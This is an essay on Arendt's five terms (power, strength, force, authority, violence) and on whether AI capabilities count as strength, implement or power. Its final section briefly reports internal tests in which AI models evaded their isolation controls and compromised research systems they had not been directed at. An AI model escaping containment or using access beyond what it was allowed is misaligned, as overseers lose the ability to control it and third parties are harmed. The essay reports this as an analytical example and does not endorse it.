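# Arendt's distinctions among power, strength, force, authority and violence, and where AI fits

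## Arendt's five terms and the view of politics they oppose

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-Jewish political philosopher who fled Germany in 1933 and settled in New York in 1941. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt*, her reputation rests mainly on *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), *The Human Condition* (1958) and her report on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. In a short later book, *On Violence* (1970), she argued that power, strength, force, authority and violence are distinct, and that political theorists had wrongly treated them all as names for the means by which some people rule others. She defined power as a group's ability to act together. She held that violence needs tools or weapons, and that it can destroy power but never create it.

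Arendt's vocabulary is relevant to artificial intelligence because "the power of AI" is a loose phrase. Someone who worries about it may mean what the systems can do, what weapons they could operate, whether people follow their instructions, or how much money they control. Arendt would treat these as separate questions.

### The occasion and the text

Arendt was writing in the late 1960s. She thought no political goal could match the destruction nuclear weapons would cause, so the superpowers now armed themselves to prevent war rather than to win it. Within states, meanwhile, violence was gaining admirers. The student movement had started out nonviolent, in the American civil rights campaigns and then in resistance to the Vietnam War. By 1969 some of its members were quoting Frantz Fanon, the theorist of anticolonial revolt, and Jean-Paul Sartre's preface to Fanon's *The Wretched of the Earth*,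 in which Sartre wrote that killing a European leaves behind a dead man and a free man. Arendt remarked that Marx could never have written that sentence. The Vietnam War also puzzled anyone who measured a country by its arsenal, since the United States was not winning despite an enormous advantage in weapons. Among the military novelties of the day, Arendt listed a forecast by the engineer M. W. Thring that robot soldiers would soon make human ones obsolete.

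Richard Bernstein (2011), in *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power*, traces the book to a heated panel on "The Legitimacy of Violence" at the Theatre for Ideas, a meeting place for New York intellectuals, where Arendt sat with Noam Chomsky, Conor Cruise O'Brien and Robert Lowell. The *New York Review of Books* printed the first widely read version, Arendt's *Reflections on Violence* (1969), in its 27 February issue. According to Thomas Meyer, who edited the current German edition of Arendt's *Macht und Gewalt* (1970), her publisher, William Jovanovich, read the essay, then a longer version she had prepared for the *Journal of International Affairs*, and pressed her to make a book of it. Meyer adds that she read a German version on Bavarian radio in July 1969 and sent the German manuscript to her Munich publisher that November. The English and German books both came out in 1970.

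In the magazine essay, Arendt complains that political science fails to distinguish "power, strength, force, might, authority, and, finally, violence". The book drops "might", leaving five terms, though the word survives on the same page in a quotation from the political theorist Alexander Passerin d'Entrèves. In the essay, Arendt doesn't indicate what she meant by "might" and defines hardly any of the six terms. She goes straight from the complaint to the special case of government. The definitions that later writers quote, and her warnings about them, come from the book.

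### "Who rules Whom?"

Arendt opposed a view she found among writers on both the Left and the Right, that violence is simply the most flagrant form of power. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills wrote that "the ultimate kind of power is violence." Max Weber defined the state as the rule of men over men by means of violence that is legitimate, or that people take to be so. The French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel saw command as the essence of power, writing "To command and to be obeyed: without that, there is no Power." Mao Tse-tung said that power grows out of the barrel of a gun.

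Arendt answered by drawing out what Jouvenel's definition implies. If power is effective command, then nothing is more powerful than a gun, because nothing gets quicker or more complete obedience. Mao would be right that political power grows out of the barrel of a gun, and Jouvenel, who was not a Marxist, would have to agree. It would also be hard to say how a policeman's order differs from a gunman's. Passerin d'Entrèves had seen this problem and tried to solve it by defining power as "institutionalized" force, meaning force qualified by law. Arendt thought his the most sophisticated treatment in the literature but still rejected it, because it makes power a milder kind of violence.

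The agreement was less complete than Arendt made it sound. She concedes in a footnote that R. M. MacIver had called coercion a criterion of the state but denied that it was the state's essence. She takes Weber's definition of power, the chance to assert one's own will in a social relationship even against resistance, from a book by Robert Strausz-Hupé, and her quotation omits the end of Weber's sentence, which adds that it does not matter what the chance rests on. Since it may rest on consent, his definition does not reduce power to violence. It does make power a matter of one will prevailing over another, which is the part of the consensus Arendt most wanted to overturn.

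Arendt thought such different writers used these words loosely because they shared a belief that the main question of politics is and always has been "Who rules Whom?" To anyone who believes this, power, strength, force, authority and violence look like synonyms, because all of them are means by which some people rule others. She traced the belief to several sources. The Greeks classified governments by whether one man, a few or many ruled, and Arendt added a modern form, bureaucracy, which she called rule by Nobody because no person in it can be held to answer for what is done. The idea of absolute sovereignty came from Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, the picture of law as commandment from the Hebrew and Christian traditions, and the idea of an instinct of domination from modern psychology.

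In the German version of *The Human Condition*, *Vita activa oder Vom tätigen Leben*, Arendt goes further back, to Plato. He modelled his division between rulers and ruled on the ancient household, where the master knew what had to be done and the slaves did it without needing to know why. Plato understood that governing a city this way would be a revolution, but his successors, she says, mistook his proposal for a description of politics as such. David Arndt (2019), in *Rethinking the Classical Legacy*, puts this argument at the centre of her project. On his reading, the assumption that rule is essential to politics came down from Plato and Aristotle, and only someone who sets it aside can see the five phenomena.

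Arendt also uses the Greek household to argue against the supposed instinct of domination. Greek citizens kept slaves to free themselves from household business and enter public life, where they met equals. If nothing were sweeter than giving orders, she says, the master would never have left home. This proves less than she wanted, because the master kept his authority over the slaves when he went to the assembly. His going there shows that he also valued something else, but not that he took no pleasure in command.

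Arendt contrasted the tradition of rule with another that she called no less old. Athens described its constitution as an isonomy, an order of equal standing among citizens. Bernstein, drawing on her book *On Revolution*, stresses that this equality came from the city and its laws, since the Greeks did not think men equal by birth. The Romans spoke of the *civitas*, the body of citizens, as their form of government. On Arendt's reading, neither the Greeks nor the Romans equated law with command. The revolutionaries of the eighteenth century went back to these examples when they set up republics. They still spoke of obedience to the laws, but they meant support for laws to which the citizens had consented and which their continuing consent kept in force.

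A robber with a knife gets unquestioning obedience, but a government that depends on its citizens' support never does, because they can always reconsider. Even people who break the law usually still support it. In a note to the 1969 essay, Arendt observes that a thief still expects the government to protect his newly acquired property; he wants an exception for himself and does not want the law to disappear. On this view, punishment deals with the exceptions and does not explain why everyone else complies.

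Arendt's own account of slavery raises a problem for this second tradition. Athenian citizens lived under isonomy, without a division into rulers and ruled, but their city depended on households in which masters ruled slaves. The citizens' equality was real. Because it existed alongside domination, however, Athens cannot show that political equality is possible without domination.

### The five terms

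Once the question of who rules whom is out of the way, Arendt thinks, the differences come back into view.

- Power is the ability of a group to act together, and it lasts only while the group holds together. Arendt mentions students who struck, successfully, against a university that paid its cafeteria workers less than the legal minimum. No single striker had that ability.
- Strength is a capacity that belongs to a single person or object and does not depend on others. Someone who can carry a refrigerator up the stairs has it whether or not anybody else is in the building.
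- Force is energy that natural or social processes release without anyone directing them. A river in flood has it, and so does the "force of circumstances" that drives a family off its farm in a drought.
- Authority is recognition that brings obedience with neither coercion nor persuasion. Pupils open their books because the teacher tells them to. A father, in Arendt's example, loses his authority if he beats his child and also if he starts to argue with it, since he then acts as a tyrant or as an equal.
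- Violence is the use of implements to hurt, destroy or compel, always as a means to some end. The robber's knife is the simplest case.

Guido Parietti (2017) calls Arendt's definitions "brief and cryptic at first glance", and Bernstein grants that they look arbitrary, as if she had stipulated them. She defends them partly on linguistic grounds. Using the words as synonyms, she argues, shows "a certain deafness to linguistic meanings", and Latin, for example, distinguished power from authority, as when Cicero placed power in the people and authority in the senate. But on at least two points she is correcting ordinary English, since she admits that we speak of a "powerful man" when we mean a strong one, and that in daily speech force is often a synonym for violence.

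Bernstein's defence is better. He argues that Arendt's definition of power has to be judged as part of a network of ideas she had been working out since *The Human Condition*, about action, speech and the fact that people are many and differ from one another. Her terms also make it easy to state a difference between a policeman and a gunman that is hard to state if power means effective command. Both may carry a gun and get what they want, but the gunman depends on his weapon. A policeman who loses his can still call on colleagues, courts and most passers-by, because many people support the law he acts under.

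Arendt attached two cautions to the list. The first is that the distinctions, though "by no means arbitrary", hardly ever correspond to "watertight compartments in the real world". Organised power often appears in the guise of authority and requires instant recognition, and no society could function otherwise. She gives the example of a New York subway train whose doors failed. The transit authorities asked the passengers to get off and they refused, which shut down the line for four hours and left more than fifty thousand people stuck. This happened without violence or organisation, because a usually unnoticed habit of recognising authority had failed.

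The second caution is that pure cases are rare, and violence and power very often appear together. Government, the example theorists usually start from, is the most misleading one, because states keep violence as a last resort against criminals and foreign enemies, which can make it seem that their power always depended on violence. Even an ordinary arrest mixes most of the list. The officer may rely on her uniform, her own muscles, the pistol she does not draw, and the readiness of everyone from the dispatcher to the judge to do their part. In such a case, it is useful to ask which of these the outcome depends on and what would happen without it.

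This second caution makes Arendt's larger claims about violence harder to test. If nearly every case is mixed, a defender of Arendt can always find some group acting together behind a regime that seems to rule by guns alone, and can credit the group with whatever the regime achieves. Her claims are only worth something if events could contradict them.

### Shifts in wording

Arendt did not always use the five words in their defined senses, even in the book that defines them. Two pages before the definitions she writes of "the strength of opinion, that is, the power of the government", and elsewhere in the book she uses "power" to mean a state, as in the great powers.

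The gap is wider in *The Human Condition* (1958). In section 28, the main discussion of power there, Arendt says that the only alternative to power is force, which one man alone can exert against his fellow men, and which a few can monopolise by acquiring the means of violence. The later book calls this violence. She describes tyranny as a combination of force and powerlessness and, a page later, as an attempt to substitute violence for power, so in 1958 she uses "force" and "violence" interchangeably. By 1970 she uses "force" for floods and circumstances, and no person can wield it. Her use of "strength" is also less consistent in the earlier book. When she explains how David beat Goliath, she speaks of "brain power" and "muscular force", both of which would be strength under the later definitions.

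The two books differ in substance on how far power depends on numbers. In 1958 Arendt calls power astonishingly independent of numbers, since a small, well-organised group can rule a large empire almost indefinitely. In 1970 she writes that power "always stands in need of numbers". The two statements can be made to agree if the second means only that power takes more than one person. But she also says in 1970 that a government's power is in proportion to the number of people who share the opinion behind it, which is hard to reconcile with a small group ruling a large empire.

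The German word for violence, *Gewalt*, also covers lawful public powers, as in *Gewaltenteilung*, the separation of powers. The title *Macht und Gewalt*, which opposes power (*Macht*) to *Gewalt*, therefore departs further from ordinary usage than the English title does. That book uses *Kraft* for force and *Stärke* for strength. In *Vita activa*, however, *Kraft* is what a body exerts in labour and a brain exerts in logical reasoning, and an apparatus or an intelligence test can measure it. A reader who assumes that *Kraft* means the same thing in both books will confuse strength with force.

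The definition of power changes too. In English, power is the ability "to act in concert". In the German text, people join with others and act *im Einvernehmen* (in agreement) with them. *Macht oder Gewalt* (2014), lecture notes from the Hochschule für Philosophie in Munich, sets this version beside Weber's definition. Arendt told her publisher that she had rewritten the commissioned translation herself, so the difference is not a translator's slip. A drilled crew can act in concert on orders without its members agreeing to much, while *Einvernehmen* requires them to come to an understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account, in which power "rests entirely on persuasion", is closer to the German.

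## Power: why it belongs to a group and never to one person

Power, in Arendt's sense, starts when several people act "in concert", or "in agreement", to do what none of them could do alone. Suppose the tenants of a building stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the heating. A single tenant who tried this would face eviction, but forty can hold out together. That ability belongs to the group, since no tenant could take it along to another building. Arendt calls power a human ability, so her wording excludes a team of AI agents, however well they coordinate.

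### From a gathering to an institution

The tenants will soon want more than one action. They choose a spokeswoman, agree on dues and write a few rules. Ten years later most of the founders have moved away, but the association still negotiates with the landlord, because the present tenants pay the dues and keep the rules. Arendt describes states in much the same way: the citizens' continuing consent to the laws gives the country's institutions whatever power they have. (The original gathering gives power its legitimacy, which she distinguishes from the justification that violence needs.)

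Arendt writes that institutions "petrify and decay" once people stop upholding them. If the tenants stopped paying their dues, the letterhead, the bank account and the bylaws would remain for a while, and an outsider could easily think the association still functioned. Utterly impotent governments have also lasted a long time, she says, because nobody tested them or because they were lucky enough not to lose a war.

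When the tenants' spokeswoman signs a rent agreement, the landlord takes her signature seriously because forty households will stand by it. Arendt thinks that when we say somebody is "in power," we likewise mean that a certain number of people have empowered him to act in their name. If the group disappears, so does "his power." She quotes Madison's remark that all governments rest on opinion and applies it to monarchies too, citing Jouvenel, whose definition of power as command she had rejected. He observed that a king, as one solitary individual, needs the general support of society more than any other form of government does, and Arendt adds that even a tyrant needs helpers.

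Arendt distinguishes support from obedience. In an appendix, she compares laws to the rules of a game. Passerin d'Entrèves had said that he conforms to such rules because he regards them as valid. Arendt goes further and says that a player conforms because he wants to play and cannot enter the game otherwise. In her view, everyone is born into a community that already has laws and can join it only by keeping them. People can try to change the laws, as revolutionaries do, but rejecting laws on principle would mean refusing to live with others.

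The comparison helps explain why most people follow most laws without thinking about the police. It is less useful for explaining consent, because people can decline to play chess but can't choose the country they are born in. If wanting to live among other people counts as supporting the laws, then a man who detests his government supports it just by staying.

In *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, the political scientist James Read (2011) argues that a voter who chooses a candidate is also, knowingly or not, voting for the practice of holding elections. He uses this to explain why Arendt calls power "an end in itself". Governments use their power for many goals, but the structure that lets people pursue goals together comes before any of them and outlasts them. Jürgen Habermas took Arendt to be describing a consensus reached through communication, but Read replies that the only consensus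 she cared about was people's agreement that they belong together, and that quarrels over policy did not trouble her.

### Numbers, and two cases from 1968

If power comes from support, the number of supporters matters. Arendt says violence can manage up to a point without large numbers of people because it relies on implements. In her account, the extreme form of power is All against One, and the extreme form of violence is One against All.

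A village that shuns one man comes close to the first limit, all against one. The villagers refuse to sell him bread, answer his greeting or give him work, and he leaves without anyone needing a weapon. At the other limit, one against all, the man would have to subdue the whole village by himself, which he could not do with his bare hands. Real cases, such as a police force, lie between the two. Comparing the limits shows that a group can get its way without weapons but a person acting alone against everyone cannot.

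Arendt argued that when a few unarmed people prevail over many, it is because the many refuse to use their power. In the late 1960s, small groups of students often shouted down lectures whose audiences had voted overwhelmingly for normal teaching. At one German university, a single dissenter did so among several hundred. Arendt denied that the minority had won by violence. The several hundred could have stopped the one at any moment, but nobody would raise more than "a voting finger" for the status quo. By looking on, amused, the majority became the latent ally of the disrupters. She asks the reader to imagine one or a few unarmed Jews trying to disrupt an anti-Semitic professor's lecture in Germany before Hitler, where the audience would not have just watched.

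The thought experiment convincingly shows that the shouting worked because of the audience's attitude, since the same unarmed act would have failed in front of a different audience. But calling the audience an ally goes too far. Several hundred people who would all like the lecture to continue may sit still because each expects someone else to get up, or because nobody wants to be in the scuffle. That failure to act together is a lack of power by Arendt's own definition, and it differs from quiet sympathy. She is also inconsistent about silence. When a population puts up with an impotent regime, she says that nobody has tested the regime, and she does not call the silent population its ally.

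Arendt's example of this at the level of a state is France in May 1968. The students meant only to challenge an ossified university system, but in Arendt's account they unknowingly tested the whole political order, which disintegrated in front of them. It was a textbook revolutionary situation, but no revolution followed because nobody except de Gaulle was prepared to take over. On paper he could have sent orders to General Massu and the other generals in Germany, but orders were not enough, so he left Paris to see them. Arendt compares the trip to the emperor's penitential walk to Canossa, since part of the army had rebelled against de Gaulle over Algeria only a few years earlier. She says he went to get the generals' support and made concessions in return.

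Arendt admits in an appendix that little is known about the negotiations. She infers what de Gaulle conceded from what happened next: an amnesty for General Salan, one of the leaders of the Algerian revolt, and the return of the exiled politician Georges Bidault and of a colonel with a reputation as a torturer. She is tempted to add the renewed honours for Marshal Pétain and de Gaulle's public statement blaming the Communist party. The order of events is weak evidence of a bargain, but her main point requires only that a head of state thought it necessary to go and secure his generals' support.

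Even so, the trip supports only half of her theory, that a commander depends on the willingness of the people he commands. It does not show that governments rest on public opinion, because de Gaulle went to secure the backing of the men with the tanks, and a follower of Mao could cite the episode too. The enormous march of de Gaulle's supporters through Paris on 30 May and his party's landslide in the June elections are better evidence for this second claim.

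### A potential that nobody can store

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt also argues that power is always a potential and cannot be stored. She finds support in the words for it: the Greek *dynamis*, the Latin *potentia*, and the German *Macht*, which she derives from *möglich* (possible) and not from *machen* (to make). A government can lock rifles in an armoury for an emergency, but it cannot keep power in reserve, because power "exists only in its actualization". Great wealth cannot make up for its loss. The only material condition power requires is that people live close enough together for action to be possible at any time, which is why she considers the founding of cities so important. Anyone who withdraws from the company of others forfeits power, however strong he is and however good his reasons.

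If power springs up when people act together and vanishes when they disperse, it is hard to see how it differs from action. The political theorist Patchen Markell raised this question in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Power, Arrest, Dispersal* (2011). He answers that the space of appearance, Arendt's term for the public setting in which people see and hear one another act, disappears as soon as the activity stops, while power lasts until the people disperse. Power doesn't exist before an action and cannot explain why anyone begins one. It keeps people there afterwards, so that others join and carry on what one person started.

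Markell was writing when the Occupy protest in New York's Zuccotti Park was nearly two months old, and he also had the demonstrations in Cairo's Tahrir Square in mind. He thought the most striking thing about both was that they lasted, which commentators missed when they treated them as moments and worried about how to make them last. The demonstrators in Cairo stayed long enough to have to organise food and waste disposal. Markell ended by asking whether the occupiers in New York would disperse when the snow came, but police cleared the camp eight days after the essay appeared.

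But citizens of a republic go home every evening, and their power is supposed to be there in the morning. William Dixon, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *When Power is Lost* (2013), writes that laws, habits and institutions, which Arendt calls "organization", preserve power from the time people withdraw into private life until they reappear. The tenants' association shows how this can be consistent with her claim that power cannot be stored. Its rulebook stores no power, because it has no effect if nobody honours it. What lasts overnight is each member's intention to turn up again and expectation that the others will.

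In *The Human Condition*, Arendt says that the force of mutual promise or contract keeps people together after they have acted and gives them a limited hold on the future. She compares promises to islands of certainty, which stop binding anyone if people try to cover the whole future with them. Earlier in the book, in section 28, she had said that power itself keeps people together once the moment of action has passed, and Markell relies on that statement. The later account is the better theory. If power holds the group together, and power exists only while the group holds together, then nothing explains why the group does not disperse. Promises give its members a reason to stay, and those who keep their promises continue to have power as a result.

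Arendt thinks power comes in different amounts, though she denies that they can be measured. She calls tyranny the least powerful form of government and says that a government's power is proportional to the number of people behind it. In *The Human Condition* she says that power can be divided without shrinking, and that institutions which check one another may generate more of it, as long as they do not end in stalemate. Read therefore overstates his complaint that power in her sense resembles an on-off switch, with no degrees between.

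### Whether it is true that no individual has power

Arendt's remark that a "powerful man" is really a strong one is wrong as a description of English usage. Read begins his survey with the Oxford English Dictionary's first meaning of "power", the ability to do something or to act upon a person or thing. He also cites John Locke, who counted both the ability of fire to melt gold and the capacity of gold to melt as powers. Hobbes defined a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good, and by that definition even a hermit has some power.

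Arndt reads Arendt as drawing out insights already contained in the original sense of the word "power", not stipulating a meaning for it. Her etymologies only partly support him, since *dynamis* and *potentia* suggest possibility but not groups. Edmund Burke's line that "liberty, when men act in bodies, is power" supports her usage better. Hers is therefore one real sense among several, but she reserved the word for it, and she conceded in *On Violence* that she was briefly yielding to the temptation to introduce new definitions. "No individual has power" is therefore true because of how she uses the word.

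But Arendt's account of power includes an empirical claim that could be false. It holds that whatever one person gets done through other people lasts only as long as enough of them go along with it. A good test is a case where one person seems to hold all the power.

A dictator depends on officers, clerks and informers to carry out his orders, so Arendt's claim holds up to this point. But "support" is ambiguous. His helpers may all want him gone, each obeying because he expects the others to arrest him if he doesn't. If that counts as support, Arendt is right about every dictator, but support then means only compliance, which she wanted to keep separate. If only willing support counts, such a regime might last for years with very little of it. She leans towards the strict sense when she calls tyranny the least powerful form of government, and towards the loose one when she describes a secret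 police and its informers as a totalitarian ruler's "power basis".

A company's chief executive can sign in its name because the board appointed her, and if the board dismisses her, her signature no longer binds the company. She keeps her judgement and energy, which Arendt would call strength, but what she could do by virtue of her office was only lent to her.

The majority shareholder is a hard case for Arendt's claim that power belongs to a group. Someone who owns sixty per cent of the voting shares can replace the board even if every other shareholder, manager and worker objects, and no group inside the company has empowered him. Arendt would have to look outside the company, to the clerks, judges and ultimately the general public whose support for the laws of property makes his votes count. He does depend on that support, and a revolution could quickly end his control. But the people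 who support those laws do not support him. Most of them have never heard of him, and they cannot withdraw their support from his shares without giving up rules that also protect their own houses and pensions. The same public support also stands behind a pensioner who owns ten shares in the company, so it cannot explain why the majority shareholder decides and the pensioner doesn't.

Several commentators cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy make a related criticism. They argue that Arendt, by picturing the economy as an enlarged household, put its questions outside politics and failed to see that modern capitalism is itself a structure of power, with very unequal costs and rewards. Her term "power" fits what the courts and the public do for the shareholder, but we need a plain word such as "control" for what he does to everyone else in the firm.

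### Power over other people

In *Power: A Radical View*, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2005) makes a general version of this objection. He calls Arendt's definition a persuasive redefinition that keeps "power to" and drops "power over". It therefore leaves out what people mostly study power to learn, which is how some people secure the compliance of others by overcoming or heading off their opposition. He grants that the definition is defensible, but thinks he can express whatever she wants to say about cooperation in his own scheme, under "influence".

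Lukes discusses Arendt alongside the sociologist Talcott Parsons, for whom power was a society's capacity to mobilise commitments for collective goals. Read thinks the resemblance is superficial, like that between whales and sharks. Parsons describes a system whose total power can grow and pays little attention to its citizens, while Arendt makes citizens central.

A study by Matthew Crenson, which Lukes admires, best illustrates what she leaves out. Crenson compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. Crenson attributed the difference largely to US Steel, which dominated Gary together with a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had several steel companies. In Arendt's terms, the people of Gary had a potential they did not use, like the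 audience in the lecture hall. That description is correct, but it leaves out the steel company.

Arndt argues that Arendt has an answer, because on his reading she distinguishes two levels of power. A ruler's command over others depends on his followers' ability to act together, and domination is one way a group can use that ability. A small class can rule a large, scattered population because its members defend themselves, keep order and enforce decrees together, while the population cannot act together. This also explains why a country with an all-powerful ruler may be weak. Arndt's example is Athens, which was relatively weak under the tyrant Peisistratus and became the strongest city in Greece after the democratic reforms of Cleisthenes. One city at two dates is weak evidence, since much else changed in between.

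His account does work for Gary, where the company and the party were organised and the residents were not. It is also close to Lukes's later view. Lukes's original definition was just as selective as Arendt's, since he counted as power only cases where one party affects another contrary to the other's interests. In the chapters he added for the second edition, he called that account one-sided and concluded that power over others is one kind of power to do things. Lukes still differs from Arendt in allowing that a single agent can have power, and the case of the majority shareholder suggests that he is right to want some term for what a single agent can have.

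Amy Allen (2025), in *The Power of Feminist Theory*, keeps both senses of power. She draws on Michel Foucault, Judith Butler and bell hooks as well as Arendt, and treats domination, resistance and solidarity as three related forms of power. Arendt contributes the idea of solidarity, which gives Allen's chapter on her its title. This approach lets us describe what the tenants have and what the landlord has, and ask how each affects the other, without first deciding which of the two counts as power.

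### Power that oppresses

Power in Arendt's sense can do harm, though Lukes might lead a reader to think it is always benign. Arendt says that a majority under no legal restraint, "a democracy without a constitution", can crush minority rights and suffocate dissent without any violence. A village that shuns a man is a small-scale example. In *The Human Condition* she describes mob rule as the attempt to substitute power for strength, in which cliques use pull and pressure to promote people who know nothing and can do nothing.

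People can also create power together and end up worse off. Read cites the sociologist Michael Mann's reconstruction of the first states, in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere around 3000 BC. Cooperation on a new scale hugely increased what these societies could do, but Mann thinks most of their people were worse off because they could no longer escape their social and territorial ties. Read concludes that the open, public kind of power Arendt valued grew out of harsher kinds and never quite separated from them, and he faults her for writing as if it came from nothing.

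Yet her own treatment of slavery supports him. Arendt calls the rule of master over slaves the most despotic domination we know of, and she argues that even this rule rested on "the organized solidarity of the masters" rather than on superior means of coercion as such. A master's slaves outnumbered him at home, and he could not use his weapons while he slept, so his safety depended on other masters coming to his aid. She quotes Xenophon, who thought the chief merit of the Greek city was that its citizens served as one another's bodyguards against slaves and criminals.

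In *The Human Condition* Arendt retells a story from Seneca about a proposal in the Roman senate to make slaves dress alike, to distinguish them from free citizens. The senate turned it down because the slaves could then recognise one another and become aware of their potential power. Modern scholars had concluded from the story that there must have been a great many slaves. Arendt, following the historian W. L. Westermann, says that they were mistaken and that the senators feared slaves appearing in public as a group, whatever their number.

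If Westermann was right, the slave-master case is weaker evidence than Arendt supposed. Slaves may have outnumbered the master in a household without outnumbering the free population. The masters could then have had numbers as well as organisation on their side, and we cannot tell from this case which mattered more. Even so, free citizens acting in concert kept slavery going without needing a tyrant.

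## Strength and force, and where the abilities of AI systems fit

In *On Violence*, Arendt uses "strength" for a capacity that is part of the character of a person or object. A wrestler proves his strength by throwing an opponent and still has it when he trains alone, and a steel beam has strength too. Organisation does not supply strength, but because Roman citizens had organisation, they did not need to be stronger than their slaves. Arendt also mentions people of "natural strength, moral or physical", so the term covers more than muscle and would presumably include a gift for arithmetic.

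Arendt adds that the many can always overpower even the strongest individual, and that they often combine for no other purpose. She thinks they do this because a group and its power turn by nature against independence. She rejects the explanation given by philosophers from Plato to Nietzsche, who attributed it to resentment, the envy the weak feel for the strong. On her account, a class that gangs up on its best pupil minds his marks less than his not needing the class. She offers no evidence for this, and envy would produce the same behaviour.

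Her own book shows that "always" is too strong. Some twenty pages later, she describes a single machine gunner holding hundreds of well-organised people at bay, though he may be weaker than any of them. The rule therefore holds for bare strength but can fail once someone has the right tool.

### How tools replace strength

Arendt places violence close to strength because people make weapons, as they make other tools, to add to the strength they already have. A tool that is developed far enough, she says, can replace that strength altogether. A man with a crowbar can lift more than he could with his hands, but he still has to push, and a stronger man can lift more with it. An excavator driver needs no more strength than a typist. A cellar pump with a float switch runs without anyone operating it. At that stage the tool has replaced human strength, and people contribute only the purpose of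 keeping the cellar dry.

Arendt had already applied this idea to computers. In *The Human Condition* she described electronic machines as substitutes for human labour power, like all other machines, and attributed their superiority to speed. She thought they proved only that Hobbes had been wrong to regard reckoning with consequences as the highest human capacity. She drew a similar line in *On Violence*, where she complained that the strategists advising governments reckon but do not think, and called thinking "uncomputerizable". Discovering a new mathematical proof is hard to describe as mere reckoning, so she probably drew the line in the wrong place. Her account of tools still holds, though, because a machine can replace strength of mind as an excavator replaces strength of arm.

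### Force, and what it means to call a social process one

Arendt describes force as "the energy released by physical or social movements". A bank run is a good example of the social kind. Each depositor decides to withdraw her own savings, perhaps for good reasons, but nobody decides that the bank should fail. Arndt considers impersonality central to the idea and adds "market forces" to the examples.

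We have to infer from Arendt's examples of force that nobody directs the movement, because her definition doesn't say so. Without that condition, the definition would also cover a civil rights campaign, which is a social movement, but she would call what its members have power. She also departs from the definition in a footnote on the pacifist Barbara Deming, where she writes of a "force of disruption" that demonstrators exert on purpose.

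The word "energy" causes a further problem. Later in the book, Arendt objects to zoologists who borrow "energy" and "force" from physics, because nobody can measure such things in animal behaviour. Nobody can measure the energy of a bank run either, so her definition is a metaphor when applied to society. It is still useful for its point that the people whose conduct makes up a social process cannot stop it individually.

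### A model's ability as strength, and as an implement

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces and chips run. Its abilities look at first like strength, since they belong to one object. In September 2026 the American company OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Working without that guidance comes close to Arendt's description of strength as "essentially independent".

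A model's ability can count as strength even though it came from other people's writing. A wrestler also had trainers, and Arendt's independence concerns having an ability, wherever it came from. The phrase "with the right tools and access" is more of a problem, because a model can do nothing without a computer to run on, whereas a wrestler doesn't depend on a particular gym. Arendt also never had to consider a strength that people can copy. Although the ability belongs to one object, the same weights can run in ten thousand places at once, and how much of the ability anyone sees depends on how many chips somebody has paid for.

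A model can also be seen as an implement whose ability serves whoever directs it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the abilities that help defenders find and repair security flaws can also help attackers steal credentials. The model's ability can still be called strength, just as a horse has strength of its own even when a carter uses it.

AI systems, like horses, can escape the control of the people directing them. The same OpenAI paper describes internal tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Unlike a car whose brakes fail, the models used their abilities competently, but in a direction nobody had chosen.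 "Implement" describes a relation between an ability and the person directing it, and the ability can remain after that relation breaks down. Strength is therefore the better basic term, and "implement" is right as long as someone is directing the ability.

In *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, Bächle and Bareis reject the idea that AI is a neutral tool with civilian and military uses. They grant that it can help medicine, research and education, but argue that it carries a particular potential for violence. One reason they give is that nobody can predict all of its open-ended uses. Another is that machine autonomy lets armies split violence into automated steps (identifying, tracking and engaging an enemy) that no longer need a person.

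Arendt knew a version of the first argument, and quotes the MIT scientist Jerome Lettvin as saying that anything a scientist did could be turned into war. But a technology's ability to serve almost any purpose is a poor reason to think its design favours one of them. Violence in Arendt's sense is also something people do with an implement for some end, so a capacity that nobody has used to hurt, destroy or compel anyone is not yet violent. The argument about automation is better, because design can determine how many people must cooperate before a weapon works, and a weapon that needs fewer people is easier to misuse. That makes some AI systems more dangerous as implements, and Bächle and Bareis would have had a stronger case if they had claimed only this.

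### Ten thousand agents

The best case that AI systems have power, the ability to act in concert, comes from mathematics. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. On 1 September they set a new internal model to work on the rest. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes around 10,000 agents working "largely autonomously".

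According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents that solved the problem sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each, and produced some 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models write. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The effort covered every open Millennium problem and a few others but resolved only one Millennium problem, and more than half of its 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his progress with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours and said the model had solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, by entirely different means. But the full Navier–Stokes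 proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Similar methods can arise independently, so the similarity does not settle the dispute, but it leaves open how much of the achievement was strength, in the sense of an ability that owes nothing to what others were doing at the time.

The word "human" in Arendt's definition already excludes the agents, so it is more useful to ask what they lack. In *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, the theologian Ohly (2024) argues that copies of one model are not really several. The processing is the same whether a model exchanges text with another model or with itself, and only the people watching tell the copies apart. He calls a model an "instrument of production" and concludes that it cannot take part in political action, because it can neither share opinions with others nor begin anything new among them.

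Ohly is right that one copy might in principle have done all the work, but it would have needed about a hundred years, and using many copies was faster. He overstates how similar the copies are, though. After a few hours, each agent has read different messages and tried different approaches, so it has information the others don't.

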